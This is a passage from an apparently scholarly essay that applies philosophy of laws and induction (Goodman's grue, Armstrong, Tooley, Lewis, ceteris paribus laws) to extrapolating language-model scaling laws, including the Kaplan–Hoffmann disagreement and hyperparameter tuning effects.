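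The fitted floors differ even more than the predictions. On the full Farseer grid, the additive law gives an irreducible loss of 0.45 and Skaling gives 0.03. The Meta group does not conclude that loss could fall almost to zero. When k is below 1, the excess loss shrinks more slowly, which can account for flattening that the additive law fits with a higher floor. None of the runs is large enough to show where the loss levels off. Because the estimate of E changes so much with the formula, it is weak evidence about the entropy of text, even when the formula predicts held-out losses well.

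### Curves with breaks

All of these laws give the loss a smooth and steadily falling curve. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, allow the slope to change. With one break, their formula is:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

The score y can be a loss or another measure of performance, and x is the quantity that grows. When x is well below d, the bracket is close to 1, and the curve is a power law with exponent c₀ and floor a. When x is well above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradually the exponent changes. Each further break adds another bracket with three more constants.

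The formula can match any smooth curve if it has enough breaks, so a close fit is no evidence for it. Caballero and colleagues therefore compared predictions for held-out points at larger scales. Their law was the most accurate on 50 of 72 image-classification tasks, and the next best formula was the most accurate on 10. On the 20 language tasks, the figures were 15 and 2. Most of these tasks measured error rates on particular problems, but five of the language tasks measured a language model's loss as its training data grew. The broken law was the most accurate on three of those five, but an ordinary power law with a floor was off by less than 0.2% on all of them. These results give little reason to add breaks to a curve for loss, though the held-out points were not far beyond the fitted ones.

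Caballero and colleagues suggest choosing the number of breaks by holding out the largest few fitting points and seeing which number predicts them best. This can detect breaks within the data but not beyond it. In one experiment they trained small models to add four-digit numbers, with more than a thousand repeats at each dataset size to average out the noise. The slope changed at about 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate accurately only once the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. In a noiseless simulation, the fit still had to include points up to about 415. They conclude that no existing method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the largest fitted run.

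A Bayesian approach might help, because it gives probabilities to many possible curves. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on artificial scaling curves to predict a probability distribution for the later part of each curve from the earlier part. Some of the curves fell steadily, some had up to three breaks, and some fell, rose and fell again. Lee and colleagues report that on real scaling data the method did better than both single-curve fits and other Bayesian methods, especially with few observations.

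The resulting uncertainty depends on which curves the model saw in training. When the visible part of an artificial curve ended on a falling stretch, Lee and colleagues never put a break in the hidden part. They say such breaks are too hard to predict, since "almost anything could happen", and that including them would make the uncertainty excessive. This is reasonable if the aim is a useful prediction for typical curves. But when a developer's losses are still falling, the error band leaves out the chance of another break, which is one of the main things the developer would want to know.

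### Goodman's grue

Goodman showed that leaving such breaks out takes more justification than it seems to. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone first sees it before some future moment t, or if it is blue and nobody sees it until after t. Every emerald anyone has seen so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations seem to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but emeralds first seen after t would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

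Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words we start with. He introduced "bleen", which swaps the two colours. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if first seen before t and bleen if first seen later.

We can easily construct a scaling law analogous to Goodman's example. Suppose the largest run so far used 10^21 FLOP. The capped curve matches curve 1 up to that point and then stays at a loss of 2.70 for all larger runs. Both curves fit every run so far equally well, but at 10^25 FLOP curve 1 gives a loss of 2.10 and the capped curve gives 2.70.

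The capped curve can also have a formula as short as curve 1's. If "capped compute" means ordinary compute up to 10^21 FLOP and exactly 10^21 above that, the capped curve is 1.7 plus 2.0 times capped compute (in the same units) to the power −0.10. If capped compute grew extremely slowly above the limit instead of stopping, people could also convert it back into ordinary compute, as they can translate between "grue" and "green".

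The comparison with emeralds is imperfect, because nobody seriously expects blue emeralds, whereas a loss curve could well flatten. Hestness and colleagues sketched a plateau at the end of theirs. The capped curve is suspicious because it flattens right at the largest run. The size of that run usually reflects somebody's budget, and it would be a strange coincidence if the loss levelled off exactly there. It would be less strange if the budget and the flattening had a common cause, such as a shortage of good text. But this argument has little force against a break further out, somewhere in the next four orders of magnitude.

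### Entrenchment, natural properties and simplicity

Goodman's own answer was that some terms are better entrenched than others, because people have used them more often in past generalisations. People have generalised many times from observed green things to new ones, but never from observed grue things. By this standard, ordinary compute is a better basis for projection than capped compute. But entrenchment does not help with the choices researchers actually face. It gives no reason to choose between Curves 1 and 2, which use the same terms in the same formula. The additive law is far better entrenched than Skaling, but it was less accurate on the 112 held-out runs. A long history of using a term also does not explain why its next use should succeed.

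Other philosophers, including Quine and Lewis, argue that we should generalise with natural properties, which correspond to real similarities between things. Two green emeralds resemble each other in colour, but two grue ones may not. It is hard to say which properties are natural without relying on the inductions we wanted to justify. Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometrical test, in which a natural property occupies a region where anything between two instances is also an instance.

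In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) applies a similar test only to measurements. He argues that a single direct measurement gives a central value and one unbroken range of error around it. Suppose someone first sees a green emerald at about time t but is unsure of the exact moment. The result is one region of colour and time in ordinary terms, but it splits into two separate regions in terms of grue and bleen, which suggests that nobody measures grue directly. Much later, someone who looks carefully at a green emerald still can't tell whether it is grue if the date of the first sighting is missing.

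Capped compute passes this test because it has no jump. A run with 10^21 FLOP, give or take 5%, has a capped compute between 0.95 and 1.00 times 10^21, which is an unbroken range. But another part of Scorzato's proposal counts against it. He treats two versions of a theory as equivalent only if they allow the same measurements with the same precision. All runs above the cap have the same capped compute, so a researcher would still need ordinary compute to tell them apart and would have to add the location of the cap to the theory, which makes the capped curve more complicated.

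However, Scorzato aims only to describe how scientists choose between theories. He does not claim that a simpler theory is more likely to predict correctly, because he considers justifying that claim to be the old problem of induction, which he does not expect anyone to solve. His account may explain why nobody fits capped curves, but a developer deciding whether to pay for a training run needs to know whether the loss will keep falling.

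Simplicity also depends on the language in which a theory is written. As Scorzato points out, you can always invent a symbol Ξ that stands for all your hypotheses together and write the whole theory as Ξ = 0. Even in a fixed language, curves 1 and 2 are equally simple, with three constants each. A simpler formula can also predict worse. A power law without a floor has one fewer constant than a power law with a floor, but its errors on held-out points were roughly 10 to 20 times as large on the five language-model losses in Caballero and colleagues' comparison.

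### What Akaike's criterion covers

In 1994, Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober offered a reason to prefer simpler formulas that does not assume nature is simple. A formula with many adjustable constants can match the random noise in the data as well as the underlying trend. New data will have different noise, so a very close fit to the old data tends to exaggerate how well the curve will fit new data. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike had worked out the size of this exaggeration in the 1970s. Forster and Sober used his result to argue that simplicity matters because it affects predictive accuracy.

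Akaike's criterion scores a formula by how probable its best-fitting version makes the observed data:

score = log-likelihood of the best fit − number of adjustable constants

Under certain statistical conditions, the score estimates how well the fitted curve will predict new data on average. An extra constant is worth including if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. With 50 runs and normally distributed errors, that requires reducing the average squared error by about 4%. A floor or a break is therefore worth adding only if the measured runs provide enough evidence for it.

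The criterion does not rule out the capped curve. If we fix the cap at 10^21 FLOP in advance, the capped formula has the same three adjustable constants as the ordinary one and fits every existing run equally well, so the two get the same score. If we make the cap's position adjustable, the capped formula loses one point, however much the two curves differ beyond the data.

Akaike's result concerns new data from the same source as the old data. For a scaling ladder, such data would come from repeating the runs at the same scales with different random starting values. The predictions of Curves 1 and 2 for those repeats would be within about 0.015 of each other, and the criterion estimates how accurate such predictions are. The mathematics contains no assumption that connects the loss at 10^25 FLOP to the losses between 10^18 and 10^21, so a high score cannot make the extrapolation safe.

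Tests on randomly chosen held-out runs have the same limitation, since most of those runs lie between others in the fit. Holding out the largest runs is a better test because it measures extrapolation. If the capped curve flattens at the largest fitted run, then of the evidence considered here, only held-out runs beyond that point could distinguish it from curve 1. But someone could then define a new capped curve that flattens after the largest held-out run, and no statistical score would exclude it. John Norton holds that facts about the particular subject, rather than general rules, license an induction. On that view, the reason to reject the new curve would have to come from what is known about training. Even if a law has predicted runs with 100 times the fitted compute, using it at 10,000 times requires a further reason to think that the slope stays the same in between.

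## How a law can apply to sizes no model has had

A scaling law gives a loss for every number of parameters, including numbers no model has had, just as Newton's law of gravitation gives a force for every mass, including masses nothing has had. Philosophers disagree about what could make a law true of such cases. Whether a developer should believe a scaling law for models of those sizes is a separate question, though some arguments about the nature of laws concern both.

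### The missing value problem

Philosophers call mass a determinable and a specific mass, such as 3 kg, one of its determinates. A functional law connects determinables by a mathematical function. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, gives the attraction between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them. Castro (2025) explains in *Non-Causal Laws* that each combination of two masses and a distance has its own determinate law. One such law is that bodies of 3 kg and 5 kg, one metre apart, attract each other with a force of about a billionth of a newton.

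Some masses may never occur. Armstrong (1997), in *Laws II*, considers functional laws the best candidates for fundamental laws, and he expects that a great many of the specific values they cover never occur. Suppose no body ever has a certain mass m. Audi (2025), in *A trope-theoretic solution to the missing value problem*, asks what makes it true that a body of mass m would interact with others as the law prescribes, a question known as the missing value problem.

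No bodies of mass m exist, so their behavior can't be what makes the law true for that mass. In standard logic, the absence of such bodies makes "every body of mass m attracts other bodies" true, but it also makes "every body of mass m repels other bodies" true. Tooley (1977), in *The Nature of Laws*, gives the example that whenever two gold spheres more than eight miles across touch, they turn red. This is presumably true, because there are no such spheres, but it is hardly a law.

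Scaling laws have the same structure as the law of gravitation. The number of parameters is a determinable, and 70 billion parameters is one of its determinates. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a loss for every combination of parameters and training tokens. Researchers have tried very few of these combinations, so nearly all of them are missing values. Some lie between measured sizes, such as 3 billion parameters when researchers have trained models with 2 and 4 billion, and others, such as 10 trillion, lie far above them. The philosophical problem is the same for both, although anyone would trust the formula more at 3 billion. Solving it would therefore not show a forecaster how far to trust a projection.

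### What could make the law true

Armstrong's answer relies on universals, which are properties understood as single things that many objects share. All 3 kg bodies, for example, have the very same mass. Armstrong holds that a law is a relation between universals, in which having one property necessitates having another. But his universals exist only in their instances, so if nothing ever has mass m, that universal does not exist and no law can involve it.

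Armstrong (1983), in *Uninstantiated laws*, accepts this consequence. He holds that there are, strictly speaking, no uninstantiated laws, and that a statement that seems to express one means that a certain law would govern the property if something had it. The functional law is a higher-order law that fixes the content of all the specific laws under it, so it also determines what the law for mass m would be. By 1997 he had adjusted this view so that the functional law connected the determinables directly, linking mass and distance to force, and mass in general existed as long as some specific masses did. Castro accepts this later version but finds it unclear how a law that connects only determinables can be causal, since a specific mass at a specific distance causes a specific force, whereas mass in general doesn't cause anything.

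Tooley also takes laws to be relations between universals, but he thinks universals can exist without instances. Sider (1992), in *Tooley's Solution to the Inference Problem*, calls these universals transcendent and describes a realm entirely separate from the material world. On this view, a law can cover a mass that nothing has, because the universal for that mass still exists and can stand in the same relation as the universals for other masses.

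The serious objection to this account is what Bas van Fraassen named the inference problem. If the universal F stands in the special relation to the universal G, then every object with F must also have G. Sider asks why a relation in a separate realm should have any such effect on ordinary objects. Tooley first answers by defining the relation as one that has this effect, but this does not explain how any relation could. He also suggests that when there is such a law, F exists only as a part of the combined universal F-and-G, so nothing can have F without having both. Sider replies that having a part does not generally mean having the whole, since someone can have a piece of a cake without having the whole cake.

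David Lewis's account needs no special relation between universals. It starts from all the particular facts about what happens anywhere, at any time. People could organise these facts into many deductive systems, in which a few axioms imply many truths. The laws are the regularities in the system that best balances simplicity with strength, which is how much information the system gives about what happens. *The Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature* (Dorst, 2018) illustrates the two extremes. A list of every particle and its location would be very strong but not at all simple, while "stuff happens" would be very simple but give almost no information.

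On this account, a functional law covers mass m because excluding m would make the law longer without describing actual events any better. This is a problem because the law for mass m is then a by-product of describing other masses. If two equally simple formulas gave the same results for every mass that occurs but different results for m, no fact about the world would make one of them right. The two loss curves with different floors are close to such a case. They nearly agree up to 10^21 FLOP but give losses of 2.10 and 2.01 at 10^25. If nobody ever trained a larger model and the existing runs fitted both curves equally well, there would be no reason, by Lewis's standards, to choose between the two losses.

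According to dispositional accounts, laws come from the powers of things. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, a 3 kg body has the power to attract a body of any mass, including mass m, so the truth about the missing value depends on what existing bodies can do. Audi objects that in existing accounts of this kind, powers "mysteriously point beyond themselves", since a power has to be directed at situations that never arise. Tooley thinks such accounts merely replace the question of what makes a law without instances true. We then have to ask what makes it true that an object has a disposition it never displays.

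Audi's own solution uses tropes. A trope, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tropes*, is a property that belongs to one object alone, such as the weight of a particular stone. Two leaves of the same shade have two separate greenness tropes that exactly resemble each other. Audi claims, unusually, that a trope can itself change. Presumably a body's mass trope could then grow from 3 kg to m and remain the same trope, so how it would behave at m depends on its own nature and not on another property that nothing has. Audi grants that this is in some ways more metaphysically adventurous than Armstrong's view. When a body gains mass, it seems more natural to say that it loses one mass and acquires another than that a single mass has changed.

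### Particles that never meet

Tooley's best-known argument concerns a harder case than a missing mass. He imagines a world with ten kinds of fundamental particle, where what happens when two particles meet depends on their kinds. There are 55 possible pairings, 45 between different kinds and 10 between particles of the same kind. Scientists have studied every pairing except the one between kinds X and Y, and have found 54 laws, none related to any other. The world is fairly deterministic, and its particles are arranged so that no X can ever meet a Y.

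Tooley thinks that in this world it would be very reasonable to believe that some law governs X and Y. But everything that ever happens there is compatible with many conflicting laws about them. He concludes that facts about particular objects and events can't make such a law true, and that only relations between universals could.

A missing mass has a place on a scale, and a function that holds for the masses on either side also gives a value for it. Kinds of particle have no such order, and Tooley stipulates that the 54 known laws are unrelated, so no function could take X and Y as inputs. This defeats Lewis's account, or at least commits him to denying that there is a law, because a law about X and Y would make the best system longer without describing any additional events. Armstrong can say that some law would hold if an X met a Y, but no higher-order law determines which one. He largely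 followed Tooley in 1978 and had doubts by 1983, when he wrote that treating such laws as counterfactuals deals fairly easily with missing values but appears unable to handle Tooley's cases.

Tooley's universals do supply a law for X and Y, but they don't help the scientists in his world predict what happens when the two meet. After 54 regular results, the scientists could reasonably expect a meeting between X and Y to have a regular result too. But Tooley himself says they could infer nothing informative from supposing that an X had met a Y. Nobody would have any reason to believe the true law rather than its rivals.

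### Larger runs and new kinds of training

None of these philosophers discusses machine learning, but the contrast between the two cases is useful there. A larger run with the same recipe resembles a missing mass, because the fitted formula already gives a loss for it. A new kind of training resembles the meeting of X and Y. Suppose a laboratory that has always trained its models to predict text now plans to reward them for finishing tasks and to score them by the share they finish. The old curve has no term for the reward and does not predict that share. A new ability raises the same difficulty if nobody has measured how it varies with scale.

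Many plans are somewhere in between.

| Planned model | What the existing runs provide |
|---|---|
| Same recipe, with a size between those of measured models | A formula, its constants, and measurements on both sides |
| Same recipe, with 100 times the compute of the largest run | A formula and its constants, but measurements on one side only |
| New architecture, same kind of text | Probably the form of the curve, but not all of its constants |
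| New training method and a new kind of score | At most, a reason to expect some regular relation |

The work of Hestness and colleagues shows how much a general pattern can help in the last two rows. They found power laws in four different fields, which is some reason to expect one in a fifth. But the exponents varied widely. With ten times as much data, the error would fall to 85% of its earlier value at one end of the usual range of exponents and to 45% at the other, so a forecaster who knows only that the curve is a power law knows rather little about the next model. The forecaster knows more about a new architecture in a field they had already studied, because only the height of the curve should change. A few small runs might be enough to estimate that height.

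Laboratories also have an advantage over Tooley's scientists, who can never bring an X and a Y together. A laboratory can usually try a new method on small models first. Once it has scores at several sizes, it can fit a curve and treat the large model's score as a missing value. This works only if the small models show measurable performance, because scores of zero at every size give no slope to extrapolate.

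### Why experiment, if laws are summaries?

Lewis's account is the most famous version of Humeanism, named after the philosopher David Hume. Humeans hold that laws summarise what happens and do not make anything happen. Dewar and Weatherall (2026), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, argue that if this were right, experiments would have little point.

Their argument starts from the fact that experimenters usually create situations that have not occurred before. In 1820, Hans Christian Ørsted found that a compass needle placed parallel to a wire turns to a right angle when a current runs through the wire. By his account, others had often placed the needle at a right angle from the start, and it had never moved. The first training run at a new scale is also such an experiment, although the developer usually has a more definite prediction than Ørsted, who had at most a rough idea.

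Dewar and Weatherall adapt Tooley's example to a world with three kinds of particle, called rock, paper and scissor. When rock meets paper, the rock particle disappears and the paper particle gains its mass and energy. Scissor does the same to paper. Rock and scissor have never met. A physicist called Lucy gets funding to bring them together, but the world ends, or she gives up science, before she can do it. Most people would say that Lucy missed a discovery. But if laws only summarise events, there was no law for her to discover, because rock and scissor never met.

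A Humean can reply that real physics is more unified than this. The known interactions might all fit into a single framework, and the best summary of them might already imply that rock beats scissor. Dewar and Weatherall answer that Lucy's experiment would then seem pointless, since the law is guaranteed to hold as long as nobody makes rock and scissor meet. A funding reviewer who accepted Humeanism could therefore reject her proposal, arguing that the result would only confirm a known law. If the reviewer doesn't know what the best summary implies, theorists could work it out more cheaply from the existing data.

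They find a problem even if Lucy succeeds and her colleagues repeat the result many times. She then knows a law that exists partly because she did the experiment. They compare this to maker's knowledge, the knowledge a craftsman has of a device because he designed it. Scientists, however, normally think they are discovering something that was already there.

The same reasoning applies to a projection. Suppose that nobody ever trains a model with more than 10^21 FLOP, and that the best summary of all the runs includes the curve with a floor of 1.7. On Lewis's account, it is then true that a run with 10^25 FLOP would have had a loss of 2.10. But a developer who made that run could still get a loss of 2.70, because the run would add a new fact to the world's history, and the best summary of that longer history might include a curve that flattens. So if the projection is true only because the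 larger run never happens, its truth is of no use to a developer who is about to make that run.

Dewar and Weatherall's second argument concerns the counterfactuals that guide experimenters. It may be a law in Lucy's world that when two particles meet, one beats the other. On Lewis's account, her experiment would then have had a winner. But if no law covers rock and scissor, the worlds where rock wins are as close to hers as the worlds where scissor wins, so "rock would have won" and "scissor would have won" are both false. Lucy would have received an answer even though there was no fact beforehand about which particle would win.

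Their third and most general argument starts from Lewis's view that laws belong to the best summary of all events, everywhere and at all times. Scientists know only what has happened near the Earth over a few centuries. The best summary of those events need not resemble the best summary of everything, and Humeans deny that anything connects the two. *Humean Disillusion* (Ismael 2023) develops a similar objection. If the world had a known, finite size, every observation would settle one more part of it and leave fewer possibilities for the rest. But if history has no fixed length, later events could outweigh any pattern so far. Ismael compares scientists to people who see a small patch of an array of positive and negative whole numbers. If the numbers are independent and the array can have any size, the patch gives no information about the array's total.

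### The Humean replies

Barry Loewer and David Albert, two leading Humeans, answered Ismael in conversation that she had only described the problem of induction, which everyone faces. They suggest that Humeans can solve it by giving a high initial probability to worlds where the early part of history is a good guide to the rest. They add that both sides must infer the whole pattern of events from a part of it, but those who believe in governing laws must then make a second inference, to a law behind the pattern, which even complete knowledge of events would not settle.

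Ismael replies that this choice of probabilities conflicts with the Humeans' own view that any event could follow any other. In the overwhelming majority of the histories this view allows, the early part is a poor guide to the whole, and Loewer and Albert would have to treat nearly all of these histories as very improbable. She compares this to deciding in advance that the Queen's underwear will match one's own socks, then looking at one's socks to find out the underwear's colour.

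Dewar and Weatherall report that other philosophers have had the same dispute, with Harjit Bhogal (2021) arguing against Helen Beebee (2011) that induction is a worse problem for Humeans than for anyone else. Everyone has to admit that a pattern might not continue, but Humeans also deny that anything in the world produces it, which Dewar and Weatherall count as a positive reason not to expect more of the same. Similarly, if you believe that the tosses of a coin are independent, a hundred heads in a row do not show that it always lands heads.

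Some Humeans have changed the account of what laws are for. Dorst proposes that the laws are the principles of the system that is most useful to creatures like us for making predictions. He uses this to explain why people hold the laws fixed in counterfactual reasoning. When we find unexpected evidence, we ask whether we would have obtained it if some hypothesis were true, and we need predictive principles to answer. For example, an engineer might find that a copy of Chinchilla has a loss of 1.97 instead of the expected 1.94 and suspect that the model processed only half of its training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives 1.97 for half the tokens, so the evidence supports the suspicion.

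Dorst's proposal explains well why scientists want laws they can use for prediction. The objection remains, though, because the system most useful for the whole of history could still differ from the one most useful so far. Dewar and Weatherall say of several such accounts, including Dorst's, that a best system may emphasise similarities between regions of the world. This does not entitle anyone to infer that an unobserved region will be similar.

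Loewer further replies, in published work, that Humean laws can do everything science requires of laws, even though they do not explain events in the metaphysician's sense. Dewar and Weatherall think this makes metaphysics irrelevant. They say the claim that laws do not govern means nothing if it has no bearing on whether to expect laws to hold in new situations.

Dewar and Weatherall's criticism of Humeanism is stronger than their case that governing laws would do better. If a relation between universals can make loss follow a smooth power law, another relation can make it follow the capped curve, which stops falling at 10^21 FLOP. All the runs so far would be the same in both cases. Believers in governing laws therefore have to explain why they expect the smooth curve, just as Humeans have to explain why they expect an orderly history when their view allows so many disorderly ones. Dewar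 and Weatherall accept that nobody can be certain of having found a law, and they recommend adjusting beliefs to the evidence, which includes the long success of experimental science. But the success of past experiments is evidence about new ones only if it is reasonable to learn from experience, which the problem of induction calls into question.

### What a forecaster can set aside

For training runs, the question of what makes a projection true usually has a much simpler answer, because training is a calculation. The program, the text and its order, the starting values and the rounding rules together determine the final loss, even if no one ever does the calculation. An actual run also needs chips that calculate correctly, but chips do this all the time, and the physical laws they depend on have countless instances. Even a Humean can therefore say that an unbuilt model has a definite loss,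 if the description of the run is complete.

A new training method also has a definite result once someone has written it down as a complete program. It resembles the meeting of X and Y in Tooley's world only in that nobody has a function that predicts the result. In Tooley's case, there may be no fact to predict, depending on the account of laws. Finding the exact result of a training run would generally require doing the calculation. A scaling law is an attempt to estimate that result from much smaller calculations, and it is true over a given range if the large calculations would also come out close to the curve.

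There are exceptions. If a run would need more text than people have ever written, its result depends on what the additional text would be like, which arithmetic can't determine. The same is true if the model learns partly from conversations with people, because the result depends on what those people would say. The philosophers' problem still applies to such runs, because the truth of the projection depends partly on human behaviour that may never occur.

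Much of the dispute about laws makes no difference to a forecast. Two forecasters with the same runs and the same initial probabilities for every possible curve will project the same loss with the same uncertainty, even if one believes in Tooley's universals and the other in Audi's tropes, because neither theory implies that one curve is more probable than another. The general doubts about Humean induction do not help with a particular forecast either. If they are sound, a Humean has no reason to expect even an exact repeat of yesterday's run to give the same loss. A forecaster needs to know how much less to trust a projection at ten thousand times the compute than one at ten times, and these doubts apply equally to both.

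Lewis took his standards for the best system from the ones that scientists use to compare hypotheses, so on his account simplicity is part of what makes something a law. But his standards apply to the complete history of the world, including all the runs that laboratories have yet to make. The simplest good summary of the runs so far may be a poor summary of the full set, so a developer who chooses the simpler of two loss curves still needs a reason to expect it to continue.

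A forecast for a planned system depends on whether the forecaster treats the system as an unmeasured point on an existing curve or as a new kind of case. Two people who agree about every measurement can reach very different estimates if one treats a new training method as a minor change to the old recipe and the other thinks the old curve no longer applies. They could make progress by training small models with the new method, without first settling what a law is.

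Dewar and Weatherall's positive proposal also leaves this issue open. They name two principles that any adequate account of laws should support. One is that the regularities in different regions of space and time all belong to a single system. The other is that this system also covers what would happen after a small, local change. If both are true, a model trained in Iceland should reach about the same loss as one trained with the same recipe in Texas, and the same laws of physics would have applied to a cancelled run if it had gone ahead. But a scaling law is not one of those basic regularities, and the principles concern places, times and small changes, so they do not imply that the losses of models with a billion parameters are a guide to the loss of a model with a trillion.

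## What must stay the same as models grow

A scaling law fitted to models with a billion parameters applies to a trillion-parameter model only if the rest of the training stays the same. Some of it always changes, because a larger model needs more text and more chips, and usually a different learning rate. Anyone who uses the law for a projection has to decide which of these changes matter.

### Other things being equal

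Scaling laws usually carry an unspoken "other things being equal", which makes them ceteris paribus laws. In the standard example, from economics, when demand for a product rises and supply stays the same, the price rises, unless, for example, there is a natural disaster or the sellers don't notice the extra demand. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, discuss Lange's dilemma for such laws. Without the "unless", the law is false, because prices sometimes fail to rise, and listing all the exceptions seems hopeless, since there are indefinitely many. But if the law ends with "unless something interferes", it may be trivial, because it may mean only that the price will rise unless it doesn't.

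Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, argue that nobody can test a law that holds only "other things being equal". Suppose the law is that loss follows a certain curve as models grow, other things being equal, and a new model misses the curve. The law could be wrong, or other things might not have been equal. To get a definite prediction, researchers have to assume that other things were equal. If they can check this assumption, they can write it into the law and drop the vague clause. If they can't, the test depends on an untestable assumption.

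Explaining every exception to a law is also not enough to establish the law. Many white substances are safe to eat, and there is presumably a good chemical explanation for each one that isn't. Earman and colleagues point out that this is no evidence for a law that, other things being equal, white substances are safe to eat. Similarly, a laboratory that finds a convincing reason for every run that departed from its scaling curve has not yet shown that the curve is right.

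The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) distinguishes comparative clauses, which require the other factors to keep the same values, from exclusive clauses, which require disturbing factors to be absent. Laws with comparative clauses are easier to test because researchers don't need to know what the other factors are. They can divide their subjects at random into two groups, change one factor in one group, and compare the results. Apart from chance differences, the groups are alike in everything else. But the result strongly confirms the law only for the population the subjects came from. In a scaling study, that population would be models of the sizes already tested.

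### Listing the recipe

The natural reply for scaling laws is to replace the vague clause with an explicit recipe. Earman and colleagues discuss a similar case in physics. A heated metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in temperature, unless someone is hammering on one end, or a rigid case surrounds it, and so on. The list of exceptions is endless in everyday language, but physicists can replace it with the single condition that no external stresses act on the bar. Earman and Roberts call a vague clause "lazy" when people could spell it out but don't bother.

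Neither work discusses machine learning, but a training recipe is easier to specify than the conditions of a market, because training is a calculation. If a laboratory publishes the program, the data and the starting values, outsiders can check whether a later run changed any of them.

Since the best learning rate changes with model size, the recipe needs rules as well as fixed settings, including a rule for the number of training tokens per parameter. It also needs a tuning rule that outsiders can check, such as "the best of 256 combinations of settings, chosen at random from these ranges".

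A more detailed recipe makes the law easier to test, but the law then covers fewer models. Earman and Roberts note that a ceteris paribus law can be true in some conditions and still give completely unreliable predictions where people want to use it, because those conditions rarely occur there. A scaling law for a fully specified recipe from 2022 could still be true of that recipe today but be of little direct use to a developer who has since changed the architecture and the data, or added reinforcement learning. That developer needs to know which changes to the recipe leave the law intact.

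### Invariance under interventions

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, suggests a way to answer this without first deciding whether a generalisation is a true law. He calls a generalisation invariant if it would continue to hold under interventions. An intervention changes one factor in a way that can affect the outcome only through that factor. Giving a drug to the healthier patients in a trial doesn't count, because they might have recovered without it. A barometer's reading falls before a storm, but nailing the needle to a low reading doesn't cause a storm, so the relation between the reading and the weather is not invariant under that intervention.

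Invariance comes in degrees, and a relation can be invariant within one range and fail outside it. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of an equation that relates a plant's height to how much water and fertiliser it receives. They consider its range narrow compared with a fundamental physical law's, but the equation still explains how height depends on water and fertiliser.

A scaling study should likewise change the model's size without changing anything else that affects the loss. Comparisons between published models from different years fall far short of this standard, since the larger models are usually newer and may have better data and architectures. These larger models are like the healthier patients in the drug trial. A single laboratory has more control, but it can still make the same mistake, as the best-known disagreement about scaling laws shows.

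### Kaplan and Hoffmann

Kaplan and Hoffmann both asked how to divide a growing compute budget between parameters and training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for the tokens. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents at about 0.5. The difference becomes large as compute grows:

| Increase in compute | Kaplan: parameters | Kaplan: tokens | Hoffmann: parameters | Hoffmann: tokens |
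|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times | 32 times |

According to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, Kaplan's advice led developers to train early language models on too little data. One of their examples is Gopher, which had only about one training token per parameter. We can estimate from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula that a model with 35 billion parameters and 700 billion training tokens would have had about the same loss as Gopher, with less than a third of the training compute. It would also have had an eighth of the parameters, so each prediction would have needed about an eighth of the computation.

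Lourie and colleagues report that Porian and colleagues traced the gap to training settings that included the length of the learning rate's warm-up and whether the tuning took account of scale. How parameters were counted also contributed. Pearce and Song found that the gap arose partly because the experiments used small models, which choices like these affect most.

How parameters are counted matters because of the embedding, a table that converts each token into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left it out, which makes model size appear to grow faster than it does. The table's size is the number of possible tokens times the width of the network, while the rest of a standard transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters. With 50,000 possible tokens, a network with 8 layers and a width of 512 has about 25 million parameters in the table and another 25 million elsewhere. A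 network with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 has about 64 billion elsewhere, and the table adds less than 1%. From the small network to the large one, the full count grows by a factor of about 1,280, but the count without the table grows by a factor of about 2,560.

The warm-up is a period at the start of training in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. If every run has a warm-up of the same length, it takes up much of a short run and very little of a long one. The short runs then do worse partly because of the warm-up, so the comparison is not a clean intervention on scale in Woodward's sense, even though the warm-up is equal in all the runs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Nancy Cartwright's suggestion that "other things being right" would often be a better reading of ceteris paribus than "other things being equal". Her reading fits here because the right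 warm-up depends on the length of the run.

Kaplan and colleagues had a smooth curve over a wide range of compute, but the advice they drew from it was still poor. The curve partly reflected how well their training settings suited models of different sizes. More runs with the same settings would have made the estimates more precise without correcting this error.

### A law for well-tuned models

The tuning problem is worst for the small models on which most scaling laws depend. Li and colleagues found that laws based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues argue that reliable laws exist at this scale but that poor tuning hides them. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, validated them on models with 67 to 134 million, and finally tested them at 268 million. At each size, they trained models with many random combinations of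 hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate.

With 4 combinations per size, no law was visible. With 16, the losses were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, a clear curve appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it predicted the larger models' losses accurately only with 256. Other choices had less influence. Choosing the settings separately for each pairing of model size and data halved the mean squared error at the test size, and lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut it by 98%, but a rough law was recognisable without either.

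Lourie and colleagues also tried six ways of counting parameters, and all six gave reasonable laws. This does not contradict what Porian and colleagues found about the embedding, because Lourie and colleagues judged each law by how well it fitted the loss, not by how it divided compute between parameters and data. The loss changes very little near the best division, so a law can predict losses well and still be wrong about how to divide compute.

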